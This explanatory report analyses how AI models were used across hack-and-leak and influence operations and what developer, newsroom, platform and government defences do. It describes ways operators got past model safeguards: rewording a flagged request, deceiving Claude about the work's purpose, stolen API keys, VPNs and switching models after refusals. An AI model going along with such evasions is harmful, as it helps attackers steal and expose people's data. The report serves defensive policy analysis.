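The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whom OpenAI banned, belonged to a much larger organisation. According to a report the user asked ChatGPT to help draft, 300 people in one province were working on influence operations. Other updates mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user called this work "cyber special operations".

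In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The draft plan had six parts, including complaints about the cost of living and emails from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that covered five of the six parts.

OpenAI used a rare hashtag mentioned in the status report to find matching posts. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork, had used the hashtag on cartoons mocking Takaichi. The site listed four of the account's five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not think its own models made them. If the account belonged to the operators, they seem to have used another AI product instead of ChatGPT for at least some of the content.

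The campaign reached almost nobody. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. OpenAI probably missed some posts, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

The user's updates also described AI use in monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. "Experimented" might mean anything from a brief trial to daily use.

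Some of the programme's methods resembled parts of a hack-and-leak operation. The user said the teams had created a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already linked a matching website to a Chinese influence operation in 2024 but does not say where the information came from. The user also quoted an official who said that operators had forged documents from an American county court to get a social media platform to remove content, but the operators did not finish that attempt.

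The case is useful mainly because it shows that work can continue after one model refuses to help. It does not document a theft of private correspondence. The user did mention hacking dissidents' livestreams, but a hacker can disrupt a livestream without copying anything.

The wider programme's posts rarely got much attention either. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by the unit on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

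A later group of Chinese accounts asked ChatGPT for insults about Li Ying, a dissident whom the "special operations" had also targeted. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on him, according to its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Given what happened in the Takaichi campaign, someone may still have written them without those models.

### Iranian hackers and Western models

In May 2026 the Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and other Western models had greatly increased the speed and scale of Iran's cyber operations. An anonymous analyst at a large security company said there were signs that the hackers were "using AI prompts the entire way".

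The article's examples all concern attacks on computers and their users, although the claim sounds like one about end-to-end assistance. The hackers used models to develop malware, write phishing messages in Hebrew and Arabic, and look for vulnerable systems. Iran International's *Iran’s military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026) summarised the findings similarly. Neither article gives an example of a model sorting stolen documents or preparing them for publication.

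The most convincing example of uplift comes from some Iranian attacks that depend on talking to a target for weeks under a false identity. An analyst pointed out that a person in Tehran who pretends to recruit for a defence contractor may have to pass as a Californian for a month. A model that corrects every message could help much more with such a conversation than with a single phishing email. Google saw APT42 using Gemini for this kind of deception.

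OpenAI told the Financial Times that Iranian users mostly wanted help with research, translation, debugging and scripts, and that its models with safeguards offered no novel cyber capabilities. This is compatible with the analyst's view, because translation is not a novel capability but is very useful to a hacker who has to write to Israelis in Hebrew.

Other claims in the article are harder to check. The United Arab Emirates said it faced more than half a million ChatGPT-assisted cyberattacks a day. A government can count attempts to get into its networks but usually can't tell from an attempt whether the attacker used a chatbot.

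The article also mentions viral AI-generated propaganda videos in which Iranian state accounts mocked Donald Trump, but nothing suggests that the videos used stolen material. *Anthropic affirme que l'Iran a utilisé Claude pour cibler des navires* describes Iranian state-aligned groups that used Claude for propaganda and surveillance inside the country. Iran evidently has people who use AI for intrusion and people who use it for propaganda, but there is no public evidence that they worked together on a leak.

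Handala, the Iranian persona that does publish stolen documents, does not appear in the Financial Times article.

### The cases by stage

The table adds three operations for comparison: Handala, the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, and a hack of Mexican government systems. GTG-20006 stole and sorted mail but is not known to have published it. In the Mexican hack, the attacker got Claude to help despite its initial objections, according to Tech Brew (2026). Researchers believe the attacker also used ChatGPT.

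"Documented" means an AI company, investigator or reporter describes AI use at that stage. "Presumed" means the known facts make AI use likely. "Not reported" covers stages where nobody mentions AI and stages that may never have happened.

| Case | Intrusion | Triage | Framing | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50029 | Documented | Documented, mainly in building the search software | Not reported | Presumed, through the same software |
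| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Not reported | Not reported | Documented, with models other than ChatGPT | Not reported; staff ran thousands of accounts |
| Iranian hackers, several groups | Documented | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mexican government hack | Documented | Documented | Not reported | Not reported |
| GTG-20006 | Documented | Documented | Not reported; no known leak | Not reported; no known leak |
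| Handala | Not reported | Not reported | Documented for one image | Not reported; public chatbots repeated one leak |

The Chinese entry for framing is less certain than the others because it depends on the labels on the cartoons and the user's own updates.

### Do any of these cases count as end to end?

Public evidence shows some AI help at every stage across different operators, which is the weakest meaning of "end to end". The examples are GTG-50029 and GTG-20006 for intrusion and triage, Handala's image as a minor case for framing, and the Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to pitch articles to editors for distribution. But those editors received opinion columns rather than stolen documents, so the evidence doesn't show that these uses of AI would work together in a leak.

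No public case shows one operator using AI at all four stages of the same operation. The closest is GTG-50029, where AI use is documented at two stages and presumed at a third.

GTG-50029 was meant to expose people's names and addresses and had no separate framing stage, so the hacker may have used AI at every stage of the operation. Even so, the case would not show whether AI could be used at every stage of a political leak, in which someone has to find the right document and persuade the public that it matters. The hacker had a mailbox that might have contained such a document, but the published accounts don't show that anyone looked for one.

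In the strongest sense of "end to end", an AI agent would run the whole operation, and the evidence falls well short of that. GTG-50029's agents did much of the technical work alone, but a person chose the targets and published the results. No agent in the six cases decided which stolen documents to make public.

### Why are there gaps?

Some operators may not need AI at the later stages, which is probably the best explanation for the GTG-50029 case. A page that returns a person's details works without an accompanying article, and a French speaker attacking French organisations does not need a translator. The Chinese programme could likewise have its hundreds of staff handle distribution.

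Anthropic reported no AI-written promotion, which is also some evidence that there was none. Its investigators followed the hacker's work from the first break-ins to the leak site, so they had a reasonable chance of noticing a request for a press release, but only if the hacker had made it to Claude.

There is quite strong evidence that operators also use other models. GTG-50029 used a Chinese AI alongside Claude, the operators targeting Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused, and the Mexican attacker apparently used two American models. OpenAI said it had blocked the Mexican attacker's attempts to break its rules, but Live Science reported that ChatGPT had produced thousands of reports on the stolen data, so OpenAI may have blocked only some of the requests.

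However, these additional models mostly did work that is already documented. In the French case, the Chinese AI helped collect and sort data, which doesn't fill the gap in framing. The Chinese case is the only one in which another model seems to have done the work that ChatGPT refused.

For Iran, the most plausible explanation is that outsiders can't see the later stages. The Financial Times reports that Iran has built much of its AI infrastructure on closed networks, using open-source and locally designed models. Fortune (2026) quotes Leeron Walter of Teramind, a data protection company, as saying that Iran doesn't need a Western model for AI-assisted attacks because it can download one. The anonymous analyst called the visible activity "only the tip of the iceberg". That may be true, but nobody outside Iran can measure the hidden activity, which could involve using AI for almost anything.

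AI companies also create some of the gap by stopping operations early. If a company bans a hacker during the intrusion, the hacker may never reach the stage of writing headlines, at least with that company's model. The public record will then contain more AI-assisted break-ins than AI-assisted leaks, even if the hackers had planned both. This doesn't explain GTG-50029 well, since the leak site already existed, but it could apply to cases that ended sooner.

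GTG-50029 also used stolen access keys for a month, so its activity looked like that of the keys' real owners. Another operator could have done the same and never been detected.

Evidence from outside the AI companies would help distinguish between these explanations. The 2018 indictment of the GRU officers listed English phrases they had looked up before publishing a post. A similar record of an operator's AI use, perhaps from a seized computer or an exposed server, could show whether a model wrote the story around a leak or the operator wrote it without help.

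## What AI developers' safeguards do at each stage

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards work better against break-ins than against the later stages of a hack-and-leak operation, because sorting documents and writing headlines look like ordinary office work.

### How the safeguards work

Each company publishes a usage policy that lists what its customers may not do. The policy gives the company grounds to close a violator's account, but it won't stop someone who intends to break the rules. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on breaking into computers and networks. The section took effect on 15 September 2025, around the time the company detected GTG-1002's espionage campaign.

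Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Separate software can block some outputs in real time. These blocks sometimes stop lawful work, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

Other systems look for misuse across conversations. Google uses automated tools and human reviewers, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The published cases are therefore a small sample that investigators chose to examine closely.

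Investigators try to connect accounts to each other and to activity elsewhere. In one case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. After banning accounts, companies often share technical traces of the operation with others who might encounter it. OpenAI has argued that its findings are especially valuable to web hosts, social media companies and independent researchers.

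Companies also restrict who can use their models. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, China or North Korea, and Anthropic blocks Iran. Anthropic limits access to its Mythos models, which are the most capable at hacking.

### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. The table quotes the most relevant words from each company's policy.

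| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | "Discover or exploit vulnerabilities in systems, networks, or applications without authorization" | "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" | "Spam, phishing, or malware" |
| Private data | "Misuse, collect, solicit, or gain access without permission to private information" | "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization" | "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent" |
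| Deceptive influence | "Create or operate fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation"; "foreign or domestic election interference" | "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" |

None of the policies names hack-and-leak operations, but a typical operation would break several of these rules. Anthropic's policy is the most specific. It bans forging government documents and compiling dossiers on people to harm them, which would cover GTG-50029's lookup service.

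### Intrusion

Developers have built more controls for hacking than for any other part of these operations. Anthropic's policy has eight prohibitions on attacking computer systems, but it exempts security work that the system's owner has authorised. Researchers can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards.

A request alone often doesn't show whether the work is lawful. A security tester and a thief may ask a model to find the same flaw in the same software. The tester has the owner's permission, but the model usually can't check that. GTG-1002 exploited this by deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work.

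OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models had "consistently refused outright malicious requests". For example, they refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's requests for an exploit and a keylogger, which records what someone types. But they did help the developer with code that also has legitimate uses, and OpenAI thinks some of it probably ended up in malware.

OpenAI found no evidence that the developer gained any ability that public sources could not have provided. That is somewhat reassuring, but the developer presumably still saved time, and OpenAI does not estimate how much.

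Safeguards failed on a much larger scale in Anthropic's 2026 cases. GTG-20006 used AI in every phase of its intrusions, and GTG-50029 got into at least 14 organisations. Anthropic disrupted both campaigns, but only after the operators had stolen a lot of data. Investigations and bans can limit what happens next, but they can't retrieve emails that someone has already copied.

Restricting the most capable models has a better record so far. Anthropic says the safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. It found no cyber misuse of either model, though it may have missed some cases.

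The case of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, provides more direct evidence. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, but none gave them access to it. They did steal working keys to several developers' released models from one AI vendor, so they could still use AI.

### Triage

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid misusing other people's private information, but a model can't easily tell how the user got it. A request to translate and summarise 15,000 emails could come from a law firm, a historian or a thief, and the emails may look identical in all three cases.

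OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and includes translation among its examples. Its investigators look at patterns in a user's behaviour rather than judging each request separately. This makes sense for triage, because a request for a summary is more suspicious if the same user has also been attacking mail servers.

There is little evidence that safeguards have helped at this stage. Claude sorted stolen data for several hackers in Anthropic's reports. In the Mexican government hack, ChatGPT apparently helped analyse the stolen data despite OpenAI's blocks.

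The closest example of a partial refusal involves a request for a surveillance system. A user in one of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring online opinion, including posts by "key persons". OpenAI says the model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. Someone with a stolen archive already has the data, so this kind of advice could still help them.

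### Framing

Campaigns and newspapers also write one-sided headlines about leaked documents, so a developer that blocked all such writing would block much ordinary political writing.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use ChatGPT to draft a speech that someone will deliver, brainstorm slogans or summarise research for staff. It prohibits them from using ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, posts or comments at scale, even if a person reviews each one first. The company also forbids fake endorsements and fake letters from voters.

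These restrictions fit mass posting better than a hack-and-leak operation. Someone who leaks one document may need only a headline and a covering note, which isn't really messaging at scale. The restrictions also apply only to messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so they wouldn't cover a leak that attacks a prosecutor or a journalist. OpenAI's rules on privacy and deception would still apply to such a leak.

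The better test is whether the user is lying about who they are. OpenAI investigators Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang said at a company event that they look for deception and hidden coordination and do not try to suppress legitimate political debate. Google likewise forbids users to deceive people by claiming that a person alone created AI-generated content. Investigators can apply both tests without deciding whether an opinion is acceptable. But a single request for a headline may not give the model any information about whose name it will be published under.

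Refusals at this stage apparently did not stop the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but they may have protected the people whom an operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name as militants. The same operator used Claude to score employees partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political criterion, the operator reworded it in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

A refusal helps most when the harm is in a particular detail, such as a person's name. It helps less when the harm is in a general argument, because the user can ask for a milder version or write the missing part.

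### Distribution

Once an operator posts something on Telegram or gives it to a newspaper, the AI company can't remove it. The company can stop the operator from using its model to make more, and it can tell the platforms what it found.

AI companies may see an operation before social media companies do, because operators often use models to plan and write. Anthropic says this often lets it disrupt a campaign before launch. But it stopped GTG-54002's network of fake news sites only after the sites had published thousands of articles. It still found that the sites shared a single hosting identifier and told other companies, which gave them a way to connect sites that looked independent.

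In the pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh, the operator used Claude to invent at least 300 news stories for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and had a program that could schedule YouTube videos a month ahead. Banning the Claude accounts would not remove any videos already scheduled, so YouTube would have to remove them.

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute. When CFR wrote about the institute afterwards, it was still publishing on its website and claiming UNICEF as a partner.

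Developers have more control over what their own chatbots repeat, as with the documents of Iran International's journalists. Anthropic also forbids its users to publish misleading material online that is meant for search engines and AI systems, including networks of sites that pretend to be independent. The fake local news sites VisionHeight found fit this description well. But the rule only applies to people who use Claude to make such sites, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from citing a site made with another tool.

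### What over-blocking costs

There is no public measurement of how often these safeguards block legitimate work by journalists or security researchers, but the policies give some idea of where this is likely to happen.

A reporter with a leaked archive needs much the same help as the person who leaked it. Anthropic's surveillance rules exempt journalism unless it serves a purpose they forbid, but its privacy rules, which cover "confidential or proprietary data", have no such exemption. Read strictly, the privacy rules might forbid some work that newsrooms already do with AI.

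Google says it may make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. OpenAI can approve particular partners for uses it otherwise forbids, but getting approval is more practical for a large newspaper than for a freelancer with a week to check a leak.

Requests for help investigating a hack can also look like requests for help committing one. A researcher helping a small charity may need a model to explain malware or reproduce the flaw that let the attackers in. Anthropic's verification programme could help, but only if the researcher applies and meets the criteria. A volunteer who does this work a few times a year may not have credentials that are easy to check.

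OpenAI's policy also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, which could arguably cover RRM Canada's test of how six chatbots handled Handala's leak. Outside tests are one of the few ways to check a company's account of its safeguards. Applying the ban to them would make those accounts harder to check, even if it also stopped some people who only pretend to be researchers. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a policy wrongly.

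Blocking too many requests would also take help away from potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. A model that refused to discuss phishing emails would be less useful to criminals, but it also couldn't help a campaign worker decide whether to click on a link.

### Operators who come back

Someone whose account is banned can still try again. The operator in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection. Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to return and has built tools to recognise their behaviour.

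Some operations return after public exposure. OpenAI wrote about the Russian operation Stop News in October 2024, and a year later OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described new accounts that the company had banned. The operators had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. Iran's STORM-2035 returned too, though its Breakout rating fell from the low end of Category Two in 2024 to Category One in 2025. The ban may have contributed to the drop, as may the end of the US presidential election, which had been one of the operation's main subjects.

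An operator may also move to a competitor, so a ban by one company is a weak safeguard. OpenAI disrupted an operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation linked to the same actor. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed report, which shows the value of sharing findings.

Regional blocks have not kept out determined operators either. The Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report, the Iranian propagandists of GTG-34001 and, according to Bot Mutiny, the Russians behind Dark Clark all used VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Iranians then told Claude their location, employers and jobs, which helped Anthropic identify them.

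### Stolen and resold access

Attackers sometimes use a customer's account instead of opening their own. Many businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the activity appears to come from the customer.

After breaking into several companies, affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50029 operated for a month using stolen keys. The keys came from Anthropic's customers rather than Anthropic's own systems.

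Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen two China-linked groups try to get round account limits. One tried to automate the registration of premium accounts. The other used software that combines accounts from several AI companies, so losing one account would matter less. Google thinks AI companies can recognise some of this traffic from network data.

Stolen access weakens checks on who the user is, but the requests still go through the developer's servers, so the model can refuse them and the developer can look for suspicious behaviour. A stolen key is therefore less useful to an attacker than a private copy of the model.

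Operators who buy illicit access to a model may get a worse product and have their own data stolen. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly connected customers to a different model and stole their login details.

Anthropic forbids unauthorised reselling. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before they offer others direct access to its models, but it is too early to say whether this has reduced resold access.

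### Open-weight models

Account controls don't apply to a model that someone has downloaded, because its developer can't see the requests and has no account to close.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by roughly half a year in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, restricting a leading closed model gives defenders about six months to prepare before an open-weight model can do similar things. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in April 2026, so on this estimate an open-weight model might have been able to do so by October or November, though the delay on that test could be longer or shorter.

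A developer can still reduce a model's hacking ability before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so an attacker who switched to the new model would still gain a lot.

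This kind of filtering would be difficult to apply to the later stages, because a model that can't summarise emails or write headlines would have little commercial value. Removing instructions for attacking a server, by contrast, leaves a model useful to most customers. Summarising emails and writing headlines also don't require the strongest model available, so a six-month delay in access to it would make little difference to someone sorting a stolen mailbox.

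Even so, operators with access to open-weight models don't always use them. OpenAI noted that the Chinese groups it banned in June had used an American model to write posts attacking American AI policy, although China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models. OpenAI could not tell why, but the groups may have found ChatGPT better at English or more convenient.

### Does monitoring only move misuse elsewhere?

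Sceptics can point to considerable evidence that one company's safeguards don't stop these operations. The campaign against Japan's prime minister continued after ChatGPT refused to help, Stop News used several companies' tools, and A2Z's operators turned up on a competitor's service. In Musser's cost model, monitoring does little to raise propagandists' costs when an open-weight alternative is available.

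The opposing view is that continuing after being blocked takes work. Operators have to replace accounts, hide their location, steal or buy API keys, and sometimes accept a weaker model. GTG-50020 tried hard to reach one particular model and failed. A state with hundreds of staff can manage this work, but a lone hacktivist might give up. Nobody knows how often that happens, because people who give up rarely appear in threat reports.

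The evidence that monitoring produces intelligence is stronger. Dark Clark's internal reports revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to NPR. One of the Chinese groups uploaded a report explaining how it thought Facebook detected fake accounts. A social media company could use such a report to improve its defences, but would probably never have seen this one if the group had run a model on its own machines.

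Displacement is probably the larger problem for triage and framing, where many models are good enough and an operator who is refused can easily switch to another. Monitoring and restricted access should help more against intrusion, where a stronger model can make a real difference and a warning may reach the next target in time. But the company often has to choose between stopping an operator and learning from one, because banning the account protects people immediately but also prevents the company from seeing what the operator does next.

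## Defences at the target, in newsrooms, on platforms and in government

An AI company can act only against people who use its models. Potential victims, journalists, social media companies and governments have defences that work regardless of which tool the attacker used.

### Protecting accounts

Stronger sign-in security protects against intrusion. In past campaigns, attackers mostly broke into personal mailboxes through phishing or stolen passwords, and journalists face the same problem. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Phishing prevention and email hygiene*, virtually every "sophisticated" hack of a reporter or newsroom involves a fairly simple email attack.

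The usual remedy is a second check after the password. In 2019 Google and academic researchers published a study of how well different checks prevented the hijacking of Google accounts. A code sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk attacks and 90% of targeted ones. No one who relied only on a security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps, fell for targeted phishing during the study.

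Microsoft estimated in 2023 that a second check at sign-in cut the risk of a break-in by about 99%, and by almost as much when the password had already leaked. The estimate for leaked passwords is relevant to the case of FBI director Kash Patel, whose personal email Handala probably got into with old leaked passwords. Microsoft's estimates may be too high, because it sells sign-in products and because people who turn on extra protection may also be more careful in other ways. Even so, the estimated effects are far larger than the gap between AI and human phishing writers in Hoxhunt's tests.

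AI does little to weaken security keys, the strongest form of two-factor authentication. A key checks the website's address and won't work on a fake login page, however convincing the email that led there. Text-message codes are more exposed because an attacker can persuade someone to read one out, and a model could help with that conversation.

Personal accounts are harder for a campaign to protect than work accounts. A campaign can require security keys on its own systems, but it can only ask staff to use them on their personal accounts, and it has even less influence over their relatives. The Iranian hackers who targeted Donald Trump's campaign in 2024 went after personal accounts.

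Good sign-in security at the target does not protect data that a supplier holds. In November 2026 Handala told Reuters that it had sent bomb threats to American prisons, and it later shared about 130 gigabytes of stolen data. The Jerusalem Post's *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states*, which carries the Reuters report, says the data included nearly 1,300 recordings that seemed to come from inmates' personal calls. Handala claimed to have got in through three companies that supply the jails. One of them, Prodigy Solutions, would neither confirm nor deny a breach, but jail officials said it had told them about a security incident. If Handala's account is right, security keys on all of a sheriff's accounts would not have protected the recordings.

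### Warning people about forgeries

A target who can't prevent the theft can still prepare for the framing stage. In 2017, Emmanuel Macron's campaign quickly told the public that the stolen files included fakes. A target can give such a warning before anything leaks, and can keep safe copies of the originals. David Satter was able to expose the tainted leak of his documents because he still had the originals.

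The warning has to be honest to be useful. A politician who calls a real email fake risks being contradicted by the other people on it, whom reporters can ask. In April 2026 Handala released what it said were the private messages of Raz Zimmt, an Israeli analyst of Iran. Zimmt did not respond to a request for comment, but a researcher in Brussels confirmed that his own conversation with Zimmt was authentic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Israeli political analyst affected by Iranian-linked cyberattack*.

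AI could make warnings that "some of this is fake" less useful over time, because voters may stop paying attention if they hear them from every candidate embarrassed by a leak.

### How newsroom rules changed after 2016

Newsrooms affect distribution most directly, but they also do triage and framing when they choose which documents to quote and how to describe them. According to Zacharia and Grotto (2020), in *The Media Must Prepare for Another Hack-and-Leak*, American journalists since the Pentagon Papers of 1971 had generally published information once they knew it was authentic and newsworthy, and treated how the source got it as a secondary concern.

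The 2016 election exposed the weakness of this rule. MPR News' *What journalists should've learned about hacked material* (2019) describes communications scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson's complaint that the press disclosed too little about its sources and took hacked statements out of context. The GRU officers behind DCLeaks had given some reporters early access to stolen files. The press called the documents "leaks" and credited WikiLeaks rather than the Russians.

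Editors accepted some of this criticism. Dean Baquet, then executive editor of The New York Times, told Sullivan (2019) that reporters should put as much effort into investigating the source and its motives as into the information. He did not regret publishing the emails, which he considered highly newsworthy. The Wall Street Journal told CNN (2019) that it applied the same standards to all material "regardless of the origin of the information", which is close to the old rule.

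By 2020 The Washington Post had written guidance on hacked material. Its editor, Martin Baron, wanted senior editors to meet as soon as such material appeared and consider whether it was newsworthy, whether it was authentic and where it came from. Reporters were not to publish merely because a competitor had, or to share claims about the material on Twitter before checking them. Zacharia and Grotto suggested that newsrooms should also rehearse for a leak, as companies do for a cyberattack, and that poorer newsrooms could share the cost of tracing where material came from.

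The same article shows that suspicion can be misplaced. Zacharia and Grotto wrote it a week after the New York Post published emails from a laptop said to belong to Hunter Biden. They thought the story had "all the hallmarks of a Russian influence operation", although they said it would be a clumsy one. The Times and The Washington Post later authenticated some of the emails, and no public evidence has shown that Russia was behind the release. An editor who rejected the story because it resembled the 2016 leaks would have been relying on a mistaken guess about the source.

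### Public interest and the hacker's purpose

In September 2024, weeks after several newsrooms declined to publish the file on JD Vance, senior editors debated the decision at an event summarised in the Ethics & Journalism Initiative's *Received Hacked Info?*. Ben Smith of Semafor argued for an "incredibly strong presumption toward publishing". He worried about newsrooms withholding material out of patriotism, and said he would judge the Iranian government's motives on the same spectrum as any other source's.

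Jacob Weisberg, who chairs the Committee to Protect Journalists, wanted more caution when a hostile power is trying to influence an election. The panel largely agreed that a source's motive should count but not be decisive, since every source has one.

The disagreement is partly about what readers lose in each case. Sewell Chan of the Columbia Journalism Review thought that knowing more about the Trump campaign's documents would probably have served the public better. Kathleen Carroll, who ran the Associated Press in 2016, was struck by how minor many of the stories from the Clinton campaign's emails now looked, and doubted that editors would run them today. The two views are largely compatible, because a newsroom can leave out trivia such as risotto recipes and still report a document that matters.

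Consistency is a harder problem. A rule that changes between elections will help one side even if nobody intends it to. Weisberg and Margaret Sullivan, the columnist who interviewed Baquet, pointed out that the press had treated the Sony hack of 2014, the Clinton emails and the Trump file differently, and they asked for neutral principles that editors could apply to every case. Smith noted the irony that Trump, who had welcomed the 2016 hack, was benefiting from lessons the press had learned through coverage that hurt Hillary Clinton.

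The editors did agree that a story should say when a foreign government may have stolen the material. This would have corrected much of what Jamieson criticised, but it works less well against Handala, which wants credit for its hacks. Reuters' report on the jail data shows what an editor can do in that case. Reuters identified the group and its links to Iran, checked the threats with jail officials, and described the inmates' calls by type and number rather than by content. This still gave Handala publicity, but it spared the people on the recordings some exposure.

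AI could make these rules harder to follow by shortening the time between theft and release. An operator who needs days rather than weeks to sort a mailbox can publish more recent material closer to a vote. Newsrooms can use the same tools to read the documents, but authenticating them often means calling people or examining technical records, which a model speeds up much less. A leak just before a vote would therefore make it harder for editors to follow Baron's instruction to value a sound decision over speed.

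The rules also matter less when readers don't need journalists to see leaked material. Chan told the panel that many people want to skip the gatekeepers and go "straight to the source". Smith had seen this in 2017, when BuzzFeed News published the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. The article explained that the claims were unverified, but the document spread without it. Chatbots may make this worse, since all six that RRM Canada tested could retrieve leaked material.

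### What platforms allow

Social media companies can limit distribution by removing posts, blocking links or showing posts to fewer people. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden and temporarily suspended some accounts that shared it, while Facebook reduced its spread to give fact-checkers time. After Senator Ted Cruz moved to subpoena Twitter's chief executive that month, the company said it would change its policy to remove hacked content only if the hackers, or people working with them, shared it directly, and to label other posts.

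That rule leaves a gap, which the columnist Max Boot described as practically an invitation to launder stolen documents through newspapers or WikiLeaks. But the earlier rule had let a company suppress a newspaper's reporting because the company was suspicious of its source. A platform can hardly close the gap without risking the same kind of suppression.

Platforms faced another leak in September 2024, when Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file. X (formerly Twitter) blocked links to it and temporarily suspended his account, saying the file revealed Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number. Meta also blocked links, but cited its ban on hacked material and on leaks from foreign operations to influence American elections.

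Platforms can apply a privacy rule immediately, because a moderator only has to see that a page contains someone's address. Such a rule also covers Handala's releases of personal details. To apply a rule about foreign operations, a platform has to know who stole the material, which may take months to establish. Neither rule does much against a group that expects to lose its accounts. JISS notes that X and Telegram have repeatedly suspended Handala's accounts and that the group has created replacements.

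In October 2026, senior Democrats accused social media and AI companies of "backsliding" on election security and asked for stronger safeguards against foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). Chatbots make the platforms' rules less effective in any case, because they can still find a page on the open web after X blocks links to it.

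### Seizing Handala's websites

Governments can act against the operators. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites used by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. Two belonged to Handala and the others to an older persona that had claimed thefts from the Albanian government in 2022. The FBI linked the four through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common method.

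The seizure had good grounds beyond the stolen documents. On one of its sites, Handala had posted sensitive details of about 190 people linked to the Israeli military or government, with threats that their homes were known. The group had also emailed death threats to Iranian dissidents and journalists abroad, including an offer of $250,000 to kill two of them.

Patel said in the announcement that the FBI had taken down "four of their operation's pillars" and was not finished. Eight days later, US law enforcement confirmed that Handala had broken into his personal email. In early April the group released Zimmt's messages, and in November it contacted Reuters about the jails.

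Handala soon moved to new websites after the seizure. JISS therefore thinks the seizure was more valuable as a formal accusation and a legal step than as a way of stopping the group. FDD also notes that Handala rebuilt quickly, and argues that the US should put more pressure on the companies that host such sites, since registering a new address is easy. The Treasury has already sanctioned some of these hosts. Handala may also have other outlets. DomainTools found a forum post from September 2026 in which a member of the MrHex network claimed that Handala had given the network information on Israeli and American targets. Some of that material later appeared on the network's sites.

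The Justice Department's announcement also mentioned a reward of up to $10 million for information about anyone who attacks American critical infrastructure on behalf of a foreign government. The reward was not limited to information about Handala, although Straight Arrow News and FDD both connect it to the group. There is no public report that anyone has collected it.

Handala's continued activity strongly suggests that the seizure didn't disable it, but these measures may still have had some effect. The seizure came three weeks into a war, when Iran had strong reasons to increase its attacks, and nobody knows how much more the group would have published with its original sites.

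### Attribution and indictments

Public attribution, an official statement of who was behind an operation, mainly counters framing. It replaces the invented source, such as a lone Romanian hacker, with the real one, which newsrooms need to know to tell readers where documents came from. Attribution can come too late to help. France took eight years to name the GRU for its attacks. American agencies blamed Russia in October 2016, before the election but after the first releases.

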